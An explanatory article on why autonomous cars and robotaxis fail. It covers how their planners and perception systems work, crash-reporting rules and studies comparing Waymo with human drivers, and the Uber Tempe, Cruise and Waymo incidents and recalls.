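# How autonomous cars fail, and whether they should follow the human drivers around them

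## How does an autonomous car decide what to do, and where can it go wrong?

An autonomous car, or self-driving car, has a computer that can steer, accelerate and brake without a person. Google began building such cars in 2009. The project later became a separate company, Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. By late 2026 several thousand driverless taxis were carrying passengers, mostly in American and Chinese cities.

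Autonomous cars make mistakes, often on streets where every human driver nearby gets the same thing right. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (Landolfi and Dragan, 2018) sorts these mistakes into four kinds and concludes that a car that misjudges a situation should use what the drivers around it are all doing as a guide. Whether that is good advice depends on how the mistakes arise, and therefore on how the car chooses its movements.

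### Who is driving?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while a human constantly watches the road and remains the driver. About half of new cars in 2025 had it, according to International Energy Agency figures in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. In China the share had reached 70.5 percent of new passenger cars by July 2026, according to an industry ministry official in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*.

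At Level 3 the car does all the driving in particular conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person may do something else until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere, but no company has built one. At Level 3 and above, engineers call the hardware and software that do all the driving an automated driving system. A robotaxi is a car that uses such a system to carry paying passengers.

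People often confuse driver assistance with driverless cars, and the difference matters when explaining failures. Landolfi and Dragan themselves cite a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its software had not detected. Autopilot was driver assistance, so a human was supposed to watch the road and brake. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has no human driver in the car to step in.

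A Level 4 system is meant to drive only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker has chosen for it. Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026) reports that some operators leave out motorways or complicated left turns at first. The domain can also shrink. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Changing the domain does not guarantee that the cars stay out of trouble. Earlier that month Waymo had changed its domain to keep cars away from freeway closures, but three days later three of them drove into coned-off sections, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500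 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

A remote human assistant can also answer queries from the car or suggest a path when the software cannot resolve a situation by itself.

Waymo is the largest operator of autonomous cars in the United States. Its November 2026 recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). By early December it was in 15 markets and had passed 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (Infobae, *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos*, 2026). Bloomberg estimated that San Francisco alone had more than 1,200 of the cars in September (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026).

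Worldwide totals are less certain. The International Energy Agency puts the number at about 8,000 robotaxis in 20 cities, according to Dnews, mainly in the United States and China, with services also in Dubai and Abu Dhabi and mostly trials in Europe. But the Chinese company Baidu says its Apollo Go service alone has a footprint of 30 cities, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. Baidu's count probably includes places such as London, where it is only testing.

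### One decision, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a two-way street at 36 km/h (10 metres per second). Forty metres ahead, a delivery van is stopped in the robotaxi's lane with its hazard lights on. A human driver would slow down, check for oncoming traffic and go round.

An autonomous car first gathers data from its sensors. Cameras record the scene in colour, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Some makers do without lidar, including Tesla, which relies on cameras. The sensors produce a stream of images and a cloud of points in space, which the car must still sort into objects such as vans. Many robotaxis also carry a detailed map of every lane's position, which their operator prepared beforehand. Roadworks can make this map out of date. According to Infobae, a sudden change to the road can leave the map in conflict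 with what the sensors detect.

Perception turns the readings into a list of objects, surfaces and signals. For this street, the list might contain a vehicle two metres wide, stopped 40 metres ahead with its hazard lights flashing; an oncoming car; and a broken line down the middle of the road. The later steps work from this list, so if the van is missing from it, they treat the lane as empty. An object can also be missing because another object hides it from the sensors, which engineers call occlusion. Here, the van hides whatever is directly in front of it, perhaps a pedestrian about to step out.

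The prediction software then estimates what each object on the list will do next. The oncoming car will probably reach the van in about four seconds. The van will probably stay put, though it might pull away. Good prediction software considers several possibilities for each object and assigns each a probability, because the right move for the robotaxi depends heavily on whether the van is unloading or waiting to turn.

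The planner then chooses a path and a speed based on the objects and their likely movements. The controller converts these into steering angle, braking and motor power, and keeps correcting as the car drifts off the path.

### How the planner chooses

Planners differ between companies, but Landolfi and Dragan set out a standard version clearly enough to work through. Their planner searches for the sequence of controls $\mathbf{u}$ with the highest total score over a short stretch of future:

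$$\mathbf{u}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \theta^{\top}\phi(x^t,u^t)$$

Here $x^t$ is the state of the car at time step $t$ (its position, heading and speed) and $u^t$ is the control at that step (steering and acceleration). The function $\phi$ measures what matters in driving, including how close the car comes to other cars, how well it keeps to a lane, whether it stays on the road and how hard it steers and accelerates. The weights $\theta$ set how much each of these counts, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The planner also needs a dynamics model to predict the state that follows from each control. This model is a set of equations or a learned function that gives a vehicle's movement in response to steering, braking and the road surface.

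Engineers can learn the weights from examples of driving instead of picking them by hand. Landolfi and Dragan collected such examples in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds weights that give the recorded behaviour a high score.

The car then carries out only the first control of the chosen sequence. At the next time step, it discards the rest and computes a new plan from its current position. This method is called model predictive control, and the constant replanning makes it usable in traffic, where a plan several seconds old may already be wrong.

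Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planner looks five seconds ahead. It adds one point per metre of progress, and subtracts three points for each second across the centre line and 1,000 for a collision. Driving straight on covers 40 metres but hits the van, so it scores −960. Braking gently to stop five metres short of the van covers about 32 metres and scores 32. Pulling out covers 45 metres with two seconds across the line and scores 39, so the car pulls out if the road is clear. If the planner predicts a collision with an oncoming car in the gap, pulling out scores −961 and braking scores highest. Once the oncoming car has passed, pulling out can again score highest.

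If this planner's horizon were only two seconds, the van would not affect its calculations until the robotaxi was 20 metres away, and the robotaxi would then have to brake much harder.

In newer systems, developers train one neural network (a large mathematical function that they adjust using examples) to handle several of these steps, or even the whole process from sensor readings to a path. Much of this training is imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving. Computertrends' *Autonomní taxi do deseti let zaplaví silnice* reports that Berg Insight, a market research firm, sees potential for large driving models to reduce the reliance on hand-written rules and so make it easier to move into new cities. This is an analyst's forecast, not a measurement of how well such cars drive. A fairly clear drawback is that if the network produces no list of objects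 along the way, engineers have no obvious record to check after a crash to find out whether the car had detected the van.

### Four ways to get the van wrong

Landolfi and Dragan's four kinds of failure are perception faults, wrong dynamics models, ignorance of traffic rules, and following rules too conservatively. Each corresponds to a different error in the sum above.

The first possible failure is in perception. The van is white against a bright sky, and the software leaves it off the list of objects. Driving straight on now scores 50, better than any other option, so the car holds its speed. To someone on the pavement, the car looks as if its driver has fallen asleep. The brake lights don't come on, or they come on very late, when the van fills the cameras' view and the software adds it to the list.

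If the dynamics model is wrong, the car can detect the van and still hit it. An oncoming car blocks the gap, so the planner chooses to brake. On dry asphalt the car would stop with five metres to spare, but the street is icy, and the tyres can slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second. The car therefore needs 50 metres to stop, and the van is 40 metres away. The onlooker sees the brake lights come on in good time and the wheels perhaps point away from the van, but the car slides into it at about 16 km/h.

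This scheme has no separate heading for wrong guesses about other road users. They fit best here because they also come from a faulty model of how something moves, in this case the oncoming car. If the software wrongly expects that car to slow down, the robotaxi pulls out into its path.

A car can also go wrong because its score leaves out a rule. Suppose the stopped vehicle is not a delivery van but a small school bus with its red lights flashing. American drivers who come up behind one must stop and wait. The car's perception system may correctly report a stationary vehicle, its size and its distance, but if the score doesn't account for the law, pulling out still earns 39 points. The car then passes smoothly and with plenty of room, which looks like good driving to anyone who hasn't noticed that the vehicle is a school bus. A traffic norm is a shared expectation about how to drive, whether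 or not a law states it, and the score can leave out unwritten norms just as easily.

In the last kind of failure, the car follows a rule too conservatively. If the penalty for crossing the centre line rises from three points a second to thirty, pulling out scores −15 and braking still scores 32. The car therefore stops behind the van and stays there during the delivery, even though the street is empty. A queue builds behind it, and human drivers look once and go round both the car and the van.

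Three of the four scenes that Landolfi and Dragan simulated illustrate kinds of mistakes from their own list. The autonomous car fails to detect a stalled vehicle, has no rule about pulling over for an ambulance, and keeps to the speed limit while everyone else drives faster. The last is arguably not a mistake, since the car is obeying the law. No scene gives the car a wrong dynamics model, and the planner assumes that the dynamics are known. Landolfi and Dragan remark only that the stalled vehicle could equally represent a patch of ice.

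### Why one incident can involve several

A car's visible behaviour rarely shows which fault caused it. A robotaxi stopped behind a van may have too strict a rule about crossing the centre line. It may have mistaken a reflection for an oncoming car, or wrongly predicted that the van was about to move off, or it may be correctly waiting for a cyclist the onlooker cannot see. Faults can also occur together, so if the car both expects the van to move and penalises crossing the line too heavily, fixing the prediction alone may not get it moving.

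Safety filings show the same mix of causes in real fleets. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety rules and oversees recalls, concerns Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to the notice, the software put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception fault. Putting too much priority on other hazards is an error in the weights, because the car gave the closure too little weight by comparison. That is different from excessive caution about a rule, and it doesn't fit naturally into Landolfi and Dragan's list.

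Good detection doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In May 2026 Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross, and then slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars had detected at least part of the hazard, and the error came later. The cause could be a bad estimate of what the car can drive through, too small a penalty for driving through water, or both.

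The clearest mixture of a perception problem and a decision problem is a collision that led to one of the November 2026 recalls. The Straits Times reports that a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would normally assume that an order to stop still holds when a passing truck blocks the view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, which suggests that the software stopped applying the order once the officer was out of view. An unbroken view might have prevented the crash, and so might a rule that the last signal stands until the officer gives another.

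## How often do autonomous cars fail, and what do the crash records show?

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers on city streets. Nobody has the numbers to work out how often they make mistakes, because American companies have to report crashes, and many mistakes don't end in one. For other companies even the crash rate is unknown, since they publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

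### What must a company report?

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required crash reports since June 2021 for both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. At first, according to the trade magazine FleetOwner, a company had 24 hours to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, left a vehicle needing a tow or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes of automated cars went into a monthly report, and even very minor ones had to be included. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

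NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened crash-reporting requirements from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash. They must report a minor one by the 15th of the next month, but only if it probably caused more than $1,000 of damage or meets some other condition, such as the automated car being the only vehicle involved. Minor crashes of cars using driver assistance are exempt. Where two companies share responsibility for a car, one report is usually enough. A drop in reports after June 2025 therefore wouldn't by itself mean that the cars had improved.

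The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A crash counts only if the automation was on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A collision between two other vehicles also counts if the automated car contributed to it, for example by braking. A company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential some details that an outsider would want when looking for the cause, including its written account of the crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

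California has collected its own reports since 2014. A company must file a form within ten days of any collision on a public road that causes injury, death or property damage (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*). The company fills in the form itself and certifies it under penalty of perjury. Older studies also used the state's disengagement reports, which count the times a test car's automation switched off or its driver took over.

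### What were the cars doing when they crashed?

In about 60 percent of the crashes with the automation on, the automated car was stopped. This figure comes from *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), in which NHTSA analysts sorted federal reports of 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 by crash type.

Light vehicles account for 1,437 of the crashes. Of these, 31 percent were rear-end crashes, and in 97 percent of those the other vehicle ran into the automated car. Another 21 percent were sideswipes and angled collisions between vehicles heading the same way, and in 94 percent of those the other vehicle hit the automated car. A further 20 percent were a mix, mostly drivers reversing into the automated car.

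Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, gives examples from the same data. In one, a robotaxi stopped at the kerb and its passenger opened a door just as an SUV was passing, and the SUV hit the door. The analysts accurately counted this as another vehicle hitting the robotaxi, but a better stopping place might have prevented the crash.

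The automated car seems more clearly at fault in the 144 crashes where it drove forward into an object, an animal, a pedestrian or a parked vehicle. About three quarters of these involved stationary or similar objects, including road debris, automatic gate arms and a chain hanging across part of a car park. In one case, the debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire. Poor perception is the obvious possible cause, but a car can also detect debris and wrongly treat it as safe to drive over.

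Wiacek's and Espeland's figures come from sorting crashes by who hit whom, which is fairly easy to do from a short written account. The analysts did not assign causes, and Espeland's slides state that "no safety claims are being made".

### Who or what caused the crashes?

Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026), in *CRASH*, used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, for this harder job. They started with 7,892 records from NHTSA's database, dropped those with no readable account of the crash, and kept 2,168 from 2021 to 2025. For each report, the model answered a fixed set of questions, including whether the car contributed to the crash, what the main cause was, and, if the car's system failed, which part failed and whether it reacted too late. They instructed the model that a stationary car hit from behind had normally not contributed, unless it could have avoided the crash.

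The model attributed 69 percent of the incidents to a failure of the car's system. It labelled 1,245 of them perception failures and 149 planning failures, together 64 percent of all reports. It also labelled 57 percent of all reports as late reactions.

 

Five researchers from Silva's group checked 50 of the model's answers, counting an answer as correct if at least one reviewer accepted it. By this lenient standard, the model was right 86 percent of the time about whether the car had contributed to the crash, but only 46 percent of the time about which part had failed. Reviewers found that up to 68 percent of the reports lacked the information to say definitively which part had failed. Crash reports rarely include which objects the car had detected, so neither a person nor a language model can reliably tell whether the car missed a van or chose a bad path.

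The sample is also flawed because it includes 352 driver-assistance cases and probably counts some crashes twice. Teoh and colleagues found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 federal records for automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024, partly because Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that handles Waymo's test drivers, had both reported the same crashes. Silva and colleagues list 172 reports from Transdev and 1,015 from Waymo, and they describe no step for removing duplicates.

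Alam and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, on 970 California reports dated October 2014 to March 2026. They gave it each report with 25 questions and told it to leave a question unanswered if its confidence was below 50 percent. A second program then sorted the answers into types of crash. The most common type, at 27.4 percent, was a rear-end crash into a stopped autonomous car. Conflicts at intersections made up 18.6 percent and lane changes or merges 16.1 percent, while 21.9 percent were too unusual or unclear to classify.

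In this study, the other road user was blamed in 83 percent of cases and the autonomous car in 14 percent. The model extracted blame from the company's own account of its crash, and Alam and colleagues treat the result as reported blame and warn against taking it as the true cause. The forms also give little detail. The autonomous car's speed was missing from 76 percent of the extracted records and the other party's from 88 percent.

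Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports themselves. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash, which left 736 crashes. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgement, or all three discussed it. They judged the automated car to be the main contributor in 52 crashes and possibly the main contributor in another 25, about 10 percent in total.

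The share of crashes blamed on the car is 69 percent in one study, 14 percent in another and 10 percent in a third, though their records partly overlap. Driver assistance can't explain the gap, because even if all 352 of those cases were system failures, they would be less than a quarter of the 1,497 that the model found. The gap is partly due to the studies counting different things, since a car can contribute to a crash without being the main contributor. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth for automated cars, because many of them were stationary when they were hit. All three studies depend on what the companies chose to record.

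### Why do other drivers run into the back of them?

Silva and colleagues found that about half of their incidents were rear-end collisions, a higher share than in NHTSA's count. They suggest this is because autonomous cars brake more cautiously than the drivers behind expect. That is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, a car that drove more like the human drivers around it would have fewer of these crashes.

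Rear-end crashes can make up a large share of autonomous cars' crashes even if people hit these cars from behind less often than they hit human drivers. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, 20 percent of Waymo's crashes were two-vehicle crashes in which someone hit the Waymo from behind, compared with 11 percent for human drivers. Yet per million miles, this happened 0.26 times to Waymo cars and 0.43 times to human drivers, a 40 percent lower rate for Waymo. The share is higher because Waymo's rates for other kinds of crash are even further below the human rates. For example, Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

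The 40 percent figure is uncertain because there were only 13 such crashes. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 65 percent fewer crashes to 3 percent more. Newer figures from Waymo also show fewer crashes with a reported injury than the company would expect from human drivers over the same distance. Up to June 2026, its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404.

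Braking could still have caused some crashes. Wiacek reports that when a driver hit a driverless car from behind, the driverless car had stopped in 78 percent of cases, was moving steadily at a lower speed in 13 percent and was slowing down in 9 percent. The 9 percent figure does not show that sudden braking was rare, because "stopped" covers both a car that has waited half a minute at a red light and one that braked hard a second ago. To tell these apart, an analyst would need both vehicles' speeds in the last few seconds before the crash, which are mostly missing from the California forms.

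### Do autonomous cars crash less than people?

The best independent comparison comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body funded by American car insurers. The institute paid for the study, but Waymo supplied the mileage figures. The researchers have submitted the paper to a journal.

The researchers' main difficulty was that people and companies report different things. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), in some cases because drivers worry about their insurance premiums. Robotaxi companies, however, were reporting even scrapes. The researchers therefore asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it.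 Of the 736 crashes, they judged that 159 would or might have been reported, and 64 of those 159 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The researchers compared them with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways. Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It adds Atlanta and also leaves freeways out of the human crash rates.

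| Crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: serious enough for a police report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo: with an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: with an air bag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

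The two injury comparisons give nearly the same percentage from very different rates. Waymo's rate for human drivers is two and a half times the institute's. The company raises the police figures to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which can have more crashes than the city as a whole. For its own cars, Waymo counts every injury crash in its federal reports, while the institute's researchers removed those they thought a person would not have reported. Both methods try to treat cars and people alike, so it is reassuring that they reach similar percentages.

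Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. Its crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

Waymo's advantage in injuries comes partly from having fewer people to hurt, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. The areas compared also don't match exactly, because the San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. The study is too small to draw conclusions about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one over that distance.

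These results should not be applied to other companies either. The institute's researchers counted 50 crashes of comparable seriousness for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but could not calculate a rate without its mileage. The results also do not cover freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones in 2026.

### How can a car with few crashes keep blocking ambulances?

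If a robotaxi blocks a fire station's exit and holds up a fire engine for two minutes, the incident isn't a crash under NHTSA's definition, and California's collision form doesn't apply, because nothing was hit. The same is true if a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, or turns across a cyclist's path and misses because the cyclist brakes.

At Waymo's rate in the institute's study, a fleet that drives ten million miles would have about 13 crashes serious enough for a police report, while human drivers would have about 41. If the fleet also blocked 30 emergency vehicles, to use an invented figure, its crash count would still be 13, or 68 percent lower than that of human drivers.

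Stopping in uncertain situations can improve an autonomous car's crash figures while making it obstruct traffic more. A planner will tend to stop the car in these situations if it penalises collisions heavily and standing still hardly at all. Stopping prevents many collisions, and the few that still happen are likely to be at low speed. But a car that stops in a narrow street can block an ambulance behind it.

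Crash counts also leave out the crashes that other people prevent. When a driver brakes to avoid a robotaxi that has pulled out wrongly, no crash is recorded. Human drivers benefit from this too, because people make room for each other's mistakes all the time. Without a count of near misses, we can't tell whether robotaxis or human drivers rely more on others to avoid crashes.

The human crash rate is also an average, which Teoh and colleagues point out includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. An autonomous car can beat that average over a year and still be the only vehicle on a particular street that fails to notice a closed lane. Landolfi and Dragan's proposal depends on whether nearby drivers are right at the moment when the car is wrong, which a yearly crash rate doesn't measure.

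NHTSA can open a defect investigation even when nothing was hit. Evidence about mistakes without a collision has to come from sources other than crash records, such as fire departments' incident counts, videos and passengers' complaints. These sources include only the cases that someone noticed and reported, and they rarely give the number of miles driven or a matching count for human drivers.

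## Why do autonomous cars miss or misread what is in front of them?

Crash reports rarely include what the software had detected, so the best evidence about perception comes from a few crashes whose logs investigators obtained and from recalls in which a company had to explain a defect. These crashes and recalls involve five different faults, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Five perception faults

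The simplest fault is that the software never puts the delivery van stopped in the robotaxi's lane on its list of objects. Perception software is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples. It proposes possible objects, gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1, and keeps those that score above a threshold. Even if the cameras record it clearly, a van lying on its side may score too low because few training examples looked like that.

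The software may also detect the van but mislabel it. If it labels the van as a cloud of steam, the planner may direct the car straight into it. Later steps use the label to predict how the object is likely to move and how much harm a collision would do, so a wrong label can be as bad as no detection.

The software can also lose an object between frames. The sensors take many snapshots, or frames, a second, and the software has to match the objects in each frame to those in the last. Engineers call this tracking, and the car relies on it to estimate where an object is heading. If the van's score dips below the threshold for a few frames, or the software fails to match the van from one frame to the next, the track ends. When the software detects the van again, it treats it as a new object and has no record of its earlier movement.

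In a false detection, the software registers an obstacle that isn't there, perhaps because of steam from a manhole or a picture of a person on the back of a bus, and the car brakes unnecessarily.

When something blocks the sensors' view of an object (occlusion), the car may miss it without any error in the software. The software can't label a child hidden behind a van, but it can allow for the chance that a child is there.

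### What do cameras, radar and lidar each do badly?

A camera can detect the color of a traffic light or a police officer's uniform, but it works poorly in darkness, fog and low sun. It also doesn't measure distance directly, so the software estimates it from an object's apparent size, its position on the road or the difference between two cameras' views. An unfamiliar object can make the estimate wrong.

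Radar works in the dark and in most fog, and it measures an object's speed directly from the change in frequency of the reflected waves. But its picture is coarse, and a basic radar may be unable to tell a stopped car from an overhead metal sign or a drain cover in the road, because all three are stationary and reflect strongly. Many older driver-assistance systems therefore largely ignored stationary radar reflections at high speed, which prevented a lot of needless braking but made the systems worse at stopping for parked vehicles.

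Lidar measures distances and shapes accurately by day and night, but its beams spread apart with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, and a horizontal chain two centimetres thick can hang between them undetected. Rain, exhaust and spray can also reflect the laser light, creating points where there is no solid object.

Carrying all three sensors helps because they tend to fail in different conditions, but the software then needs a way to handle conflicting readings. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, a car that always brakes will brake for the radar's false alarms, while a car that waits until the camera also detects the obstacle loses the radar's advantage in fog.

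### Why not brake for everything?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet meets 1,000 real obstacles in a month, along with a million harmless things that look slightly like obstacles, such as shadows and wisps of steam. The fleet's engineers can set the confidence threshold at three levels:

| Threshold | Real obstacles missed | Times a car brakes for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 10,000 |
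| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 100 |

With the threshold for treating something as an obstacle set at 0.5, the software mistakes only one harmless thing in a thousand for an obstacle. More than half of the fleet's braking is still needless, because harmless things are so much more common than real obstacles. Raising the threshold to 0.8 prevents 900 needless stops but makes the software miss 40 more obstacles.

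Needless braking can be dangerous because a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway may be hit from behind, and a supervising driver who gets used to false alarms may start to ignore real ones. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into sudden braking by Tesla cars using driver assistance, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Tesla had begun removing radar from the models involved the year before, but the timing alone doesn't prove that this caused the braking.

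Engineers can reduce the effects of this trade-off by making the car slow gently for a doubtful object and brake hard only for a likely one. They can also require an object to appear in several frames in a row. This removes many brief false detections, but at ten frames a second, waiting for three frames takes 0.3 seconds, and a car doing 45 mph travels six metres in that time. Only better sensors or software can reduce both kinds of error at once.

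### The Tempe crash of 2018

Uber, the ride-hailing company, had to make this trade-off when developing its automated driving system. On the night of 18 March 2018, it was testing a modified Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US body that investigates accidents and makes safety recommendations, obtained the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did from the moment it first detected the pedestrian. The car was travelling at about 45 mph.

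| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
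| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The car detected her from about 110 metres away, and the system reported no sensor faults. But it mislabelled her, and each change of label made its prediction worse in two ways.

The first was that the software assumed a goal for an object based on its label. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary, so the object counted as an obstacle only if it was already in the car's path. The software also assigned no set goal to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross if it kept that label and measured the person's movement, but it never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account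 for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. Her recorded positions formed a line across the road towards the car's lane, but after each new label the software started again from a single position, from which it could not work out her direction. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the goal it assumed she had and predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane instead of across it.

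As a result, the car didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It had planned to steer round her to the right, but by then she had moved too far into its lane. If it had predicted her path 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was about 46 metres from her, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, even under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

When the software did recognise the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it used the delay to let the software check the hazard and the employee take over. The car didn't alert her when that second began.

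After that second had passed, Uber's design let the car brake up to its limit only if that would avoid the collision completely. If it wouldn't, the car was to sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the employee would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show during the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing cause. Uber relied on her to correct its software's mistakes but did too little to make sure she was watching.

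The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car slowed enough for her to get across in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

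NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber changed the software afterwards. The new version kept an object's past positions when its label changed, dropped action suppression and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. Uber ran the sensor data from Tempe through it and reported that the car would have labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is little evidence of how the software would perform at 45 mph. Uber gave up developing its own system and agreed to sell the division to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020.

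### The Cruise crash of 2023

In a San Francisco crash involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, the worst perception error came after the impact. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

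Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to examine the crash, found that the software had misidentified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over and clear the lane after a minor side impact, which is reasonable after a collision with another car but dangerous when a person is under the wheels. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software did not track them.

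A human driver who had just hit someone would know that she must still be close by, even if she had disappeared from view. Cruise's software did not assume this once it had lost track of her. Even without better detection, a simple rule that a car stays where it is when it has hit a person, or may have hit one, until a human has checked would have protected her.

Cruise made roughly that change in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars. California had already suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

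### Poles, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over in an alley to collect a passenger when it drove into a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", its estimate of the harm that a collision would do. The poles in the alley stood at the same level as the driving surface, with no kerb to separate them from it, and Waymo's map did not mark a hard edge there. Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless cars in June 2024.

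The car had therefore detected something but underestimated how much it mattered. Software needs a score of this kind, since a car that treated a drifting plastic bag like a concrete block would keep stopping. But hitting a solid object is much worse than stopping for a harmless one, and utility poles are common. Waymo corrected the map and changed the software to give more weight to avoiding poles.

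In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The company knew of at least 16 such collisions, none of which had injured anyone, and had updated the cars by the end of 2024. NHTSA had begun looking into Waymo a year before the recall, partly because its cars were hitting clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

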